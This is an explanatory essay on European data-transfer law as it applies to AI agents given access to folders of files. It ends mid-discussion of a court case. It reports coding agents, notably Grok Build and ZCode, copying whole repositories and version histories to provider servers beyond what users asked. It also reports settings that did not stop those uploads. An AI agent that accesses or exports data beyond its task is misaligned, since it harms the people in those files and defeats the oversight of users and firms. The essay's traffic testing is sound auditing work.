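# Data transfer law and AI agents that upload whole folders to the cloud

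## Agents, folders and the basic notions of European data protection law

European data protection law restricts the sending of personal information to countries outside Europe. The restriction is in the fifth chapter of the main statute, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. That chapter fits best where a company sends known records to a known partner abroad, such as a payroll file to a parent company in Chicago, and it fits AI agents less well. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it open files, run commands and call online services on a user's behalf. People now give agents access to whole folders of personal and company files. Many of the models run on servers belonging to American or Chinese companies, so a file that an agent opens in Europe is often sent to one of those companies.

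### How an agent works on files

An agent has two parts, which usually run in different places. The agent software is an ordinary program, such as a command-line tool or a desktop app, and typically runs on the user's machine. It can list a directory, open a document or start another program. The model is a large neural network that produces text, including requests for the next action. The strongest models need far more computing power than an office laptop has, so the provider runs them in data centres.

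*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains how the software on the user's machine communicates with the model on the server in Codex CLI, the company's agent for programmers. When the user types a request, the software adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a short description of the machine, including the path of the current folder, and sends all of it to the server. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a "tool call", such as a command to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model produces a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

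If the command opens a file, the output is the file's contents. In Bolin's example, the model requests a command that prints a README, the text file that describes a software project. The software runs the command and includes the README's text in the next request to the server. The model "reads" a file only in this sense, since it cannot access the disk itself and works only on what the software has sent it.

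Codex also sends the same text repeatedly, because it includes the whole conversation so far in each request instead of relying on the server to store it. Suppose an agent opens 40 invoices of equal length, one at a time. The request after the first invoice contains one invoice, the next contains two, and the last contains 40, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 invoice-lengths of text. The first invoice has then been sent 40 times. As Bolin acknowledges, the volume grows with the square of the number of steps. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. All the copies go to the same company, so the repetition matters mainly when something goes wrong. If the agent accidentally opens a medical certificate at the third step, every later request includes it until the session ends or Codex condenses the conversation.

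Providers often describe this kind of software as local. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page in the manual for its programming agent Claude Code, the program "runs locally" and sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. The commands run on the user's machine, but the model does not. Anthropic's research app has the same split. According to *How Claude Science works with your data*, an organisation installs the app on its own computers, and the app calls models that Anthropic provides. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the provider's systems have to decrypt the text before the model can work on it.

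In the browser version of Claude Code, copying starts earlier, because Anthropic's servers clone the whole project into a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, regardless of which files the task needs. How long Anthropic keeps the data depends on the account. Under commercial terms the period is normally 30 days, though some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. On a consumer account it is also 30 days, or five years if the user lets the company train models on the data. An employee who uses a private subscription at work may therefore send the employer's files to Anthropic under quite different terms from the ones the employer signed.

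None of this is technically necessary. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes set-ups ranging from agents with every component on the premises to services run entirely by an outside company, with any mixture in between. The address to which Codex sends its requests is configurable, so a firm could use the same software with a model on its own hardware. But a product that someone installs and starts using the same afternoon will seldom run entirely on the firm's own hardware. How much of a folder leaves the machine differs between products, and researchers have measured it for coding agents.

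### The example folder

In an invented example, a 12-person accounting firm in Lyon keeps its client papers in one shared folder of 6,200 files. An accountant starts an agent on an office computer, gives it access to the folder and asks it to match each of 40 invoices from March with a payment in the bank records. The agent's model runs on servers in the United States.

The folder also holds payroll files, sick notes, passport scans, the confidential papers of a client planning a merger, and a customer database with 20,000 names. The 40 invoices make up about 0.6 per cent of the files. The accountant does not mention the other files or tell the agent to stay out of them.

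### Personal data and who answers for them

Under the GDPR, personal data means information of any kind about a "natural person" whose identity is known or can be worked out. A natural person is a living human being, who may be identifiable indirectly, for instance through an identification number or location data. The customer database and the payroll contain personal data, and so does an invoice that names a self-employed plumber. The names and salaries of the managers in the merger papers are also personal data. The price the company hopes to get is not, however damaging a leak would be, because a company is not a natural person. Contracts and professional secrecy may protect the price instead.

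"Processing" is an equally broad term that covers consulting data and disclosing them by transmission. The law therefore applies whenever the agent opens a file containing personal data, even if nothing from the file appears in the final answer.

The definition of personal data is in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, and that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament settles its position. The dispute is largely about pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, so the proposal would change little for a folder full of plain names.

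Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of personal data. These are data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or membership of a trade union. Processing them is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or an obligation under employment law. The sick notes are health data, and a payslip with a deduction for sick leave may be too. The photograph in a passport scan becomes biometric data only when someone uses special technical means, such as face recognition, to identify the holder.

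The law assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The Lyon firm is the controller for its own employees' payroll. For records that it handles strictly on a client's instructions, it may be only a processor, with the client as controller, and it then needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in a further processor. An AI company can be a further processor. In the AEPD's analysis, an outside service that receives personal data as part of the controller's own task acts as a processor. If the service also uses the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model, the controller has to find out and check whether that use is lawful.

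Even identifying the recipient can take some work. A customer may reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and according to Anthropic, requests made through Microsoft go on to Anthropic's own infrastructure. A firm that knows only which company bills it may therefore be wrong about who holds its files.

### Purpose, necessity and the rule on transfers

Two of the general principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for agents. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that the organisation should determine the purposes when it collects the data. Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose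 requires. An employee's sick note in the Lyon folder was put there to calculate that employee's pay and has no bearing on whether a stationery supplier has been paid.

The AEPD illustrates minimisation with the example of someone who needs to know whether a certain employee is on the guest list for an event. Downloading the list would answer the question but also expose everyone else on it, while asking the organiser about that one employee would answer it without exposing the others. According to the authority, minimisation depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives, whether a human assistant or an agent carries it out. The authority also warns that uncontrolled access to an organisation's files can lead to processing on a massive scale, contrary to the minimisation principle.

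British regulators, who apply a UK version of the GDPR with the same principles, share the concern. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that widespread use of agents could make data minimisation and purpose limitation harder, among other things. In a summary of the ICO's report, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) uses the term "purpose creep" for the temptation to define the purpose of an open-ended task so broadly that almost any access seems to serve it. For example, "put the March accounts in order" would justify opening far more files than "match these 40 invoices to payments".

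These principles apply even if the data never leave France. Chapter V of the European Union regulation adds further conditions for sending personal data to a third country, which is any country outside the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Personal data may go to a third country only by one of the routes listed in the chapter. The aim is for people to keep the protection of European law when their data leave the EEA.

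The routes are:

- an adequacy decision (Article 45);
- appropriate safeguards (Article 46), which include standard contractual clauses, binding corporate rules, codes of conduct and certification;
- derogations for specific situations (Article 49).

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators, gives criteria in *International data transfers*, its guide for small businesses. Roughly, a transfer occurs when an exporter bound by the GDPR discloses personal data to an importer, meaning a separate controller or processor in a third country.

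A valid transfer route does not excuse an exporter from the GDPR's general principles. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, describes a two-step test. The transfer must first comply with the rest of the GDPR, like any other processing, and only then does the exporter look for a route under Chapter V. The first step applies even under an adequacy decision, the most generous route. *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that such a decision lets data flow as though they had stayed inside the EU. But even inside the EU, the Lyon firm would have no good reason to send 20,000 customers' names to an outside company to check 40 invoices.

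### What the exporter must know beforehand

To apply these rules, an exporter needs to know a fair amount about its transfers. The EDPB tells exporters to start with "know your transfers", which means they map where the personal data go and verify that they send only what the purpose requires. The GDPR also obliges most organisations to keep a record of their processing that includes the kinds of data, the kinds of recipients and any transfers to third countries. For agents, the AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify the third parties behind each system involved. If an agent causes transfers without the guarantees of Chapter V, the AEPD advises the controller to consider redesigning it or choosing another type.

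An agent determines much of which data it processes, and who receives it, while it is running. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The agent uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service and sends an Italian phrase to a translation service outside the EEA. It then finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". The scheduling request has led the agent to process health data, with recipients the user never chose. Navaie thinks the GDPR's principles still work well enough in such cases, but that checking compliance once, on paper, before the system starts does not.

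The AEPD recommends starting the analysis by comparing the agent to a human assistant, and an employer doesn't know in advance which papers a human assistant will take out of the cabinet either. But when a bookkeeper in Lyon opens the wrong file, its contents stay in the office, whereas an agent that uses a model in the United States sends the file abroad by opening it.

In the invented case, the agent might find that the first 16 invoices match, but that the seventeenth is for €1,840 and the bank records show a payment of €1,480. The model sensibly requests a search for the supplier's name across the whole folder. The supplier is a former employee of one of the clients, so the search brings up lines from an old payroll file and a sick note, and the software adds them to the next request it sends to the model. Before the run, the accountant could have named the task and the company that provides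 the model, but nobody could have listed the files that would leave the office, because the agent chose each one based on what it had found in the one before.

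## What coding agents were measured sending to the cloud

In the Lyon example, each file left the office because the model requested it. Data can leave in two other ways. The agent software may copy the whole folder to the provider in the background, regardless of what the model requests, or it may pass data to a tool that another company runs, such as a translation service.

An instruction like "open only the invoices" can limit what the model reads, but it doesn't affect a background copy, because the model isn't involved in making it. If the firm's software made such a copy, all 6,200 files could be on the provider's servers before the agent had matched the first invoice.

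Nearly all the public measurements are of coding agents, whose users tend to know how to inspect network traffic. Most of the evidence on background copies comes from two of these agents, Grok Build from Elon Musk's xAI and ZCode from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### The traffic analysis of Grok Build

In July 2026 the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded the traffic of Grok Build version 0.2.93 (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The researcher routed the traffic through an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent software and the internet. Encryption normally hides the contents of requests from such a program, so cereblab set the computer to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy could then decrypt each request, log its size and destination, and pass it on. The test files contained fake passwords and unique marker strings, so any marker in the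 traffic could be traced to the file it came from.

The first finding concerned files that the agent did read, including a .env file, where programmers keep passwords and access keys. The file's fake password appeared in full in a request to the model. The software also packed the password into an archive of the session and sent the archive to a separate storage address, where xAI's server accepted it. Judging by names in the program's code, the archive was bound for storage that xAI rents from Google Cloud.

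For the next test, cereblab planted a marker in a file and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening anything. The file was in a repository, a folder in which the program Git records every saved version. Grok Build uploaded the entire repository anyway, with 47 files and its full history. cereblab unpacked the intercepted upload and found the unopened file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

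The model probably obeyed the no-read prompt while the program around it copied the folder. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the recording does not show that the model disobeyed, since the upload used a different channel from the model's. In a separate control run, cereblab found no trace of an unopened file in the requests to the model.

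The most widely quoted numbers come from a repository of about 12 GB, filled with random files that the agent never read. In one session, the agent sent 192 KB in requests to the model and uploaded 5.10 GiB (about 5.5 GB) to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much. After the account reached its usage limit, the server began refusing requests to the model, but the uploads continued.

The ratio may not be typical, because it depends on how large a repository the tester chose. The upload from the 47-file project was only 152 KB. The ratio would also have been higher if cereblab hadn't stopped recording while data were still being sent. More importantly, the volume grew with the size of the folder, regardless of the task.

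Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the software from uploading the repository, and xAI's server still reported that uploading was enabled. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the setting controlled whether xAI could train models on the data, not whether the data left the machine.

cereblab also listed what the tests had not proved. They measured transmission and storage, and could not show that xAI trained on the files. Nor did they establish that a whole 12 GB repository would arrive, that no account setting could stop the upload, or that xAI's documentation failed to mention it anywhere. cereblab did not test files that a project tells Git to ignore. An earlier draft had wrongly concluded that the large uploads failed. That draft relied on a tool that watched a single process, and the data were leaving through another one.

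The tests used code, but users' reports suggest that Grok Build also copied folders that were not code projects. A commenter on cereblab's page found 339 queued uploads in the program's log, including a session in which the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes another user who ran the program in a home directory and reported that it uploaded documents, photos, videos and a password manager's database. These accounts are less well supported than the recorded tests, but the folders they describe are the closest in the Grok Build case to the Lyon firm's.

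### xAI's response

The uploads stopped on 13 July because xAI had changed a setting on its server. cereblab ran the same version of the program six more times and saw no uploads. The Hacker News reports that a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could then have turned the uploads back on without users installing anything.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI, said it never keeps code from business customers who have a zero-retention agreement. It directed other users to a command called /privacy. When cereblab tested the command, it turned out to control how long xAI retains data and did not block what the program sends. For the law on transfers this is an important difference, because data that a company abroad deletes an hour later have still gone abroad.

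xAI published the program's code on 15 July and said it had turned off retention by default. Willison found remnants of the upload function in the code, altered so that it only returns an error. xAI also said in the announcement that it had respected users' choice when they disabled uploading. cereblab's test of the "Improve the model" setting seems to contradict this, but xAI may have meant another setting. The commenter who found the 339 queued uploads also found a line that users could add to a configuration file. It stopped the program from copying whole repositories, but few users would have known about it.

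CyberInsider reports that the company acknowledged keeping coding data from some users during the early beta. The company did not explain why Grok Build had uploaded whole repositories.

Musk promised that all the data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In its announcement of 15 July, xAI described the deletion as complete in one sentence and as under way in another. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* notes that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* adds that it was unclear how many users were affected, whether anyone had opened the files, and how customers could check the deletion.

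### What other coding agents sent

cereblab ran a similar comparison on rival products, which The Hacker News summarises. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no copy of the repository. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before it finished.

The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer versions of all three programs. It ran each program three times and found no planted markers or repository copies in the nine recordings. Apart from requests to a model, the only large transmission was about 400 KB of usage statistics from Codex, which contained no file contents. This evidence is consistent with cereblab's, but it is limited to one prompt on one machine with default settings. It also shows little about how much these agents send during real work.

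A provider can have an ordinary reason for copying more than the model asks for. A large project doesn't fit into a single request, so the agent needs some way to find the relevant parts. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026), a Chinese report on the ZCode affair, describes three designs:

- The agent searches the folder on the user's machine and sends only the passages it finds.
- The software builds an index of the whole project beforehand, so that the agent can look things up by meaning as well as by keyword.
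- The provider copies the project to a machine in its own data centre and the agent works there.

The first sends the least data but can miss files that matter. The third requires a full copy, and the user should know that from the start.

The amount of data uploaded during indexing depends on how the provider builds the index. Accounts differ on how Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, does this. Gergely writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Cursor builds the index on the user's machine and sends only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Huxiu, citing a technical description that Cursor published in 2026, reports that the first indexing uploads every file and later rounds send only the parts that have changed. If Huxiu is right, every file passes through Cursor's servers at least once, even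 if the company doesn't keep it. Nobody seems to have published a recording of the traffic that would settle the question.

### ZCode

The ZCode case began in September 2026, when ferstar, a Chinese developer, was clearing disk space and found a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's data folder (ferstar, 2026, *Inside ZCode*). A status file next to it showed that ZCode had packed up a commercial project of about 345 MB and tried 564 times to upload it.

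ferstar took the program apart to see where the file was meant to go. Before each upload, ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission and received an encryption key. It then compressed and encrypted the project and sent it straight to storage at Alibaba Cloud. The key could only lock the file. The matching key that opens it stayed with Z.ai, so the encryption kept outsiders out but left the provider able to read everything.

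Those 564 attempts all failed. Huxiu reports that ferstar checked the router's records and confirmed that the 313 MB archive never left the local network. The program's records showed that the server did receive a much smaller archive, a copy of a public project with 538 files that was about 15 KB after encryption. A second developer, Feng Ruohang, looked for the same behaviour on his own machine. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, writes that Feng saw at least three files uploaded, while 杨 (2026), in *企业发函追责，智谱 ZCode 事件进入“合规拷问*, reports that Feng had confirmed at least one. ferstar's findings are strong evidence of what ZCode was built to do but weaker evidence of how much it sent.

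As with Grok Build, the visible settings did not stop the upload. One governed training, and another whether the server indexed a copy it had already received. The program made copies before each prompt, up to 62 times in one session, and when ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode made a new one within about half an hour. The privacy policy at the time mentioned only text, files and code that users submitted in conversation.

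Z.ai apologised on 18 September. It traced the uploads to a feature that produces an online guide to a project and was on by default at launch. The company said it destroyed the data as soon as the guide was ready. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) notes that the company now states in its documentation that the feature doesn't read Git's history folder. Most of the files on the list that ferstar recovered were from that folder.

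The company then removed the feature and the upload code and published the program's source. ferstar checked the new version and found no uploads. Z.ai also documented the deletion more thoroughly than xAI did. It invited a Chinese research institute and a security firm to inspect the storage area at Alibaba Cloud, according to 吕 (2026) in *智谱完成ZCode开源并整改，承诺相关代码数据未用于模型训练*. The institute found no data in the storage area, and the firm confirmed that the area itself was gone. These inspections are better evidence than a promise, but they cannot establish whether someone had copied or read the files earlier. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), which calls Z.ai by its Chinese name, reports that the full audits remain unpublished and that any past access or decryption remains undisclosed.

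A small customer, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, wrote to Z.ai on 19 September with 12 demands. ifeng's *智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复* (2026) quotes a Chengming manager as saying ZCode uploaded 34,549 files, about 425 MB, from six workspaces. The letter says the material included database passwords and employees' personal information. Z.ai's staff called the letter untrue, and nobody has independently checked the figures.

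In the letter, Chengming also demanded to know which company was responsible and whether the data had left China, because Chinese law, too, sets conditions for sending personal information abroad. Chengming had signed a contract with a company in Beijing, but the program sent requests to an entity in Singapore, and the files were meant for Alibaba's storage. 杨 adds that ZCode's English privacy policy says personal data are usually processed in Singapore. A European customer would need the same information before choosing a transfer route, but Chengming had to ask for it after the fact.

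### Why version history matters

In ferstar's list of 42,411 files, Git's own folder made up 86.6 per cent of the data, and current source code and documents only about 13.4 per cent. The largest part of the Git folder was a store of large files such as images, and most of the rest was the record of earlier versions.

Git is designed to keep every saved version of a project. If a programmer saves a password in a project on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, anyone with the full history can still retrieve it. The same applies to a list of real customers that someone once used as test data. Each saved version also includes the name and email address of the person who made it, so the history of almost any shared project contains personal data even if the code has none.

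After the Grok Build findings, The Hacker News advised users to replace every password the program could have sent, including deleted ones. That remedy doesn't work for an employee's medical history, which can't be replaced. If the Lyon firm deleted a former employee's sick note, a copy of the current files would leave it out, but a copy with version history would still include it.

### Outside tools and office files

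Much less is known about what agents pass to outside tools. Huxiu warns that connecting an agent to other services, such as cloud storage, lets data reach more places, but it offers no measurements. cereblab recorded Grok Build contacting Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use software, but did not establish that any file contents went there. A proxy on the user's machine can record only what leaves that machine, so it will not show if the provider's server forwards part of a file to a search service.

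No comparable traffic analysis of office, email or browser agents appears to have been published either. The nearest evidence concerns a different Grok product, which builds small web apps from a description. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm Claroc found 35,578 of these apps that opened without a sign-in. They included a hospital staff roster and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) gives a count only for the medical exams. These cases show that people put health and personnel records into AI tools without checking who can see them. They are not evidence about background copying, because the data was exposed through public access to finished apps.

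The Lyon firm could run cereblab's test by planting a marker in a sick note and checking whether the marker leaves the office while the agent matches invoices. The result would hold only for the software version and server settings tested. xAI reduced Grok Build's uploads without changing the program on anyone's computer, and a provider could increase uploads in the same way.

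## When an agent's upload counts as a transfer to a third country

If the marker from the sick note turned up in a recording of the Lyon firm's traffic, the firm would know that the note had left the office, but not yet whether the firm had made a transfer under Chapter V. That depends on who sent the file, who received it and which country the recipient is in, and a recording shows these things only in part.

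The GDPR does not define "transfer" and there is little case law, so the fullest account of what counts as one is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the regulators who enforce the GDPR wrote them. The EDPB cites one 2003 judgment on the word's meaning, in which the Court of Justice found that publishing personal data on a website whose host was in the EU was not a transfer.

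### The three criteria

For the EDPB, an upload is a transfer if all of the following are true:

1. A controller or processor (the exporter) is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter discloses the personal data to another controller or processor (the importer), or makes the data available to it.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR applies to it as well.

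The ordinary version of the Lyon case meets all three criteria. The firm works from an office in France, so the GDPR applies to it. Its agent software sends the contents of files to the provider, a separate company in the United States. The criteria set no minimum size, so uploading a single invoice that names a self-employed plumber is as much a transfer as uploading the whole folder.

The firm is an exporter even for records it handles only as its clients' processor. In one of the EDPB's examples, a German company hires a French processor, which passes the data to a sub-processor outside the EEA. The French processor is the exporter and must make sure the transfer has a legal route, but the German company is also responsible and could be liable. The Lyon firm's clients are in the German company's position, so they may be held responsible for transfers they don't know about.

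An exporter can disclose data without sending a file. The EDPB's examples of making data available include creating an account, granting access rights, accepting a request for remote access and handing over the password to a file. Showing data on a screen in a third country is enough to count as a transfer. If an agent runs on an American company's servers and logs into the exporter's storage, a transfer therefore takes place when the agent views a page, even if it saves nothing.

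An upload is a transfer only if the recipient is a separate party. The EDPB describes an employee of a Polish company who opens its databases from his laptop on a business trip outside Europe. This is not a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. A Lyon accountant who ran an on-device model in a New York hotel would not be making a transfer either. If the accountant used an American provider's model instead, the firm would be disclosing the files to the provider, and Chapter V would apply.

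American providers that sell to Europeans may have to follow the GDPR themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) still treats uploads to them as transfers, because US law may conflict with the GDPR, US authorities may demand the data, and people in Europe may find it hard to enforce their rights in the United States.

When an upload fails one of the criteria, Chapter V does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does, including the duty to keep data secure. The EDPB thinks a controller might conclude that some processing abroad is unlawful even though no transfer takes place, and might have to forbid employees to take laptops to certain countries.

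### Controllers and processors along the chain

Agents tend to bring in companies that were not involved before. To work out their roles, the AEPD advises a controller to ask how it would relate to the same company if it did the task without an agent. If everything runs locally, there are no further roles to assign. Otherwise the role depends on what the outside service receives and why:

- A service that only supplies information such as opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role in data protection law.
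- A service that translates, stores or reasons about personal data for the controller's task is a processor. This covers most providers of models.
- A service that receives no personal data in the text itself, but links the requests to a user in order to remember earlier ones, is also a processor.
- An organisation that receives personal data for a task of its own is a separate controller. The AEPD's example is an insurer to which a clinic's agent sends the costs of treatment.

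For the Lyon firm's own payroll, the AI provider is the processor, and a cloud company that runs servers for the provider is a sub-processor. For client records, the client may be the controller and the firm its processor, which would make both the AI provider and the cloud company sub-processors.

A provider can have two roles for the same file. If it answers the accountant's request and later trains a model on the invoice, it is a processor for the answer and most likely a controller for the training. A contract that calls the provider a processor does not settle its role, because the EDPB assigns roles according to what each party actually does.

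An importer can be a controller or a processor, so these roles do not determine whether an upload is a transfer. They do affect which contracts the parties need and who must inform the people concerned. If personal data go to another company's model, the AEPD expects the controller to tell both the people whose data are in the files and the employees who use the agent.

### A private person's home folder

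Suppose the accountant asks an agent to sort a private folder of tax returns, letters from friends and a daughter's vaccination record. The accountant is not an exporter, because the GDPR does not apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This household exemption also covers the friends' and the daughter's data.

A separate rule covers only the accountant's own data. The EDPB does not regard data subjects, the people the data are about, as exporters when they give their own data to a company. In its example, Maria in Rome types her address into the website of a clothes shop outside the EEA. The shop collects the address directly from her, so there is no transfer. But if the shop targets European customers, the GDPR applies to it. If such a shop then passes Maria's address to another company outside the EEA to process the order, it is making a transfer,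 even if both companies are in the same country.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider. In cereblab's tests, Grok Build's archives appeared to go to storage that xAI rents from Google Cloud. If Grok Build had uploaded a European consumer's holiday photos this way, the consumer would not have exported them, but xAI might have when it passed them to Google.

The rules are less clear for a folder that mixes personal and work files. An accountant who freelances at weekends is a controller for those clients' data, and handling it is not a purely personal activity. The EDPB applies the GDPR to each processing operation separately, but it doesn't discuss a single operation that copies both family photos and a client list. The sensible reading is that uploading the client list is a transfer and uploading the photos is not. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guidance but notes that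 such use may also raise compliance questions.

### An employee's personal account

The household exemption does not apply even if an employee does the firm's work through a private subscription, because matching a client's invoices is not a household activity.

The firm is probably the exporter. The EDPB treats an employee as an integral part of the employer, and says that an employee who sends data to another company abroad makes a transfer on the employer's behalf. The firm would then have exported its files to a company it has no contract with. If the consumer terms allow training, that company may also be a controller in its own right.

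The answer is less clear if the firm has forbidden private accounts. An employee who ignores the ban arguably acts alone and becomes the exporter. The argument is stronger if the employee takes the customer list for their own business than if they only want to finish the firm's invoices sooner. The EDPB's example doesn't settle this, because it is about an employee doing what the employer expects. The AEPD warns organisations against blaming individual users for faults in the organisation's own design and governance, which suggests that an unenforced ban would not protect the firm very well.

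### An Irish contract and American servers

Many American companies serve European customers through a subsidiary in Ireland. If the Lyon firm signs with such a subsidiary and the American parent runs the servers, the firm's disclosure to the Irish company is not a transfer, because Ireland is in the EEA. The Irish company then discloses the data to its parent, and that disclosure is a transfer, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors. The Irish company is the exporter, and the Lyon firm, as controller, shares responsibility for the transfer.

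This analysis follows the chain of contracts, but the agent software on the office computer may send the files straight to a server in Virginia, bypassing Ireland. If the data's route determines who the exporter is, the Lyon firm is the exporter, because it discloses the files directly to the American parent. None of the EDPB's twelve examples covers data that takes a different route from the contracts. Chapter V applies either way, so the difference mainly affects who has to sign the transfer clauses with the parent.

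CEDPO (2022), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, anticipated this kind of problem in its comments on the draft guidelines. It complained that the missing definition creates uncertainty, especially in agreements with multinationals.

### Storage in Frankfurt with access from the United States

A transfer can occur even if the files stay on a server in Frankfurt. The EDPB gives the example of a processor outside the EEA that looks at data stored in the EU to provide technical support. Each European customer is then an exporter, and the processor is the importer. The same would apply if the provider sent passages from files stored in Frankfurt to a model in the United States.

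The EDPB sees no transfer if an EU subsidiary processes the data only in the EU and nobody outside the EU, including the parent company, has access. This holds even if foreign law allows foreign authorities to demand data from the subsidiary. A transfer takes place only if the subsidiary complies with such a demand. If it does so against the customer's instructions, it becomes a controller for that disclosure. The customer is supposed to consider this possibility before hiring the subsidiary, because controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

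In a common arrangement that falls between these examples, American engineers can get into the system only in an emergency. If they hold a permanent login, the provider has granted them access rights, which the EDPB lists as a way of making data available. If somebody in Frankfurt has to approve each request, the transfer probably occurs on approval. The guidelines do not specify how a regulator should treat a login that nobody has ever used, although the wording "makes available" suggests that it counts as a transfer.

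### A translation service chosen at run time

If one of the 40 invoices is in Polish, the agent might find an online translation service, send it the text and carry on. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a commentary on the Spanish guidance, points out that one prompt can set off a chain of such steps without a human decision at any of them.

If the invoice contains personal data and the service is outside the EEA, sending the text is a transfer. The exporter depends on which part of the agent made the call. If the software on the office computer contacted the service, the firm is the exporter. If the AI provider's server contacted it, the provider is the exporter of this second disclosure, because it passed on data it held for the firm. Chapter V also covers such onward transfers from one third country to another.

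The firm will usually have no contract with a service that the agent found a moment ago. The EDPB's criteria don't require one, so the upload can still be a transfer, but it lacks one of the things that could have made it lawful. The agent might also click "I agree" to get access. The AEPD warns that agents could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf this way, and wants controllers to prevent agents from consenting without some form of control. It also recommends lists of approved services, which would mean that a person again decides in advance which translator to use.

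### An upload nobody ordered

The hardest case is a background copy of all 6,200 files, which neither the accountant nor the model would have asked for.

This is comparable to the search that turned up a former employee's sick note. Nobody named that file in advance either, but the agent opened it while doing the job the firm had given it. Inside Privacy's summary of the Spanish guidance, *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, explains that processing remains attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means, which for the sick note is the firm.

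With the background copy, these two conditions come apart. The firm deployed the software, but the provider decided to copy the folder and knew what the copy was for. This leaves at least two possible answers:

- The firm is the exporter. It installed the software and gave it access to the folder, and the EDPB's criteria do not require the exporter to know what it discloses.
- There is no exporter, because the provider took the files for a purpose of its own. The EDPB accepts that disclosures without an exporter exist, but the example it gives is a person who hands over their own data, and a sick note in the firm's folder is somebody else's.

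The case for treating the firm as the exporter seems stronger. Otherwise, people whose data a provider had copied abroad without permission would have less protection under Chapter V than people whose data a firm had sent deliberately. A processor that goes beyond its instructions and sets its own purposes counts as a controller for that processing, so the firm and the provider could both be responsible for the copy. A regulator judging the firm's conduct would still consider what it knew, and a firm that kept using a program after researchers had published its upload behaviour would find it hard to claim that the upload was unexpected.

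### Coded and encrypted data

All of this assumes that the uploaded data are personal data. The Lyon firm could replace the 20,000 names in the customer database with codes and keep the list matching codes to names in the office. The firm could still identify everyone, but the AI provider might not be able to.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors about compensation. It gave the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several of these people complained that nobody had told them about the disclosure, according to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor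 (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found against the SRB. The General Court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

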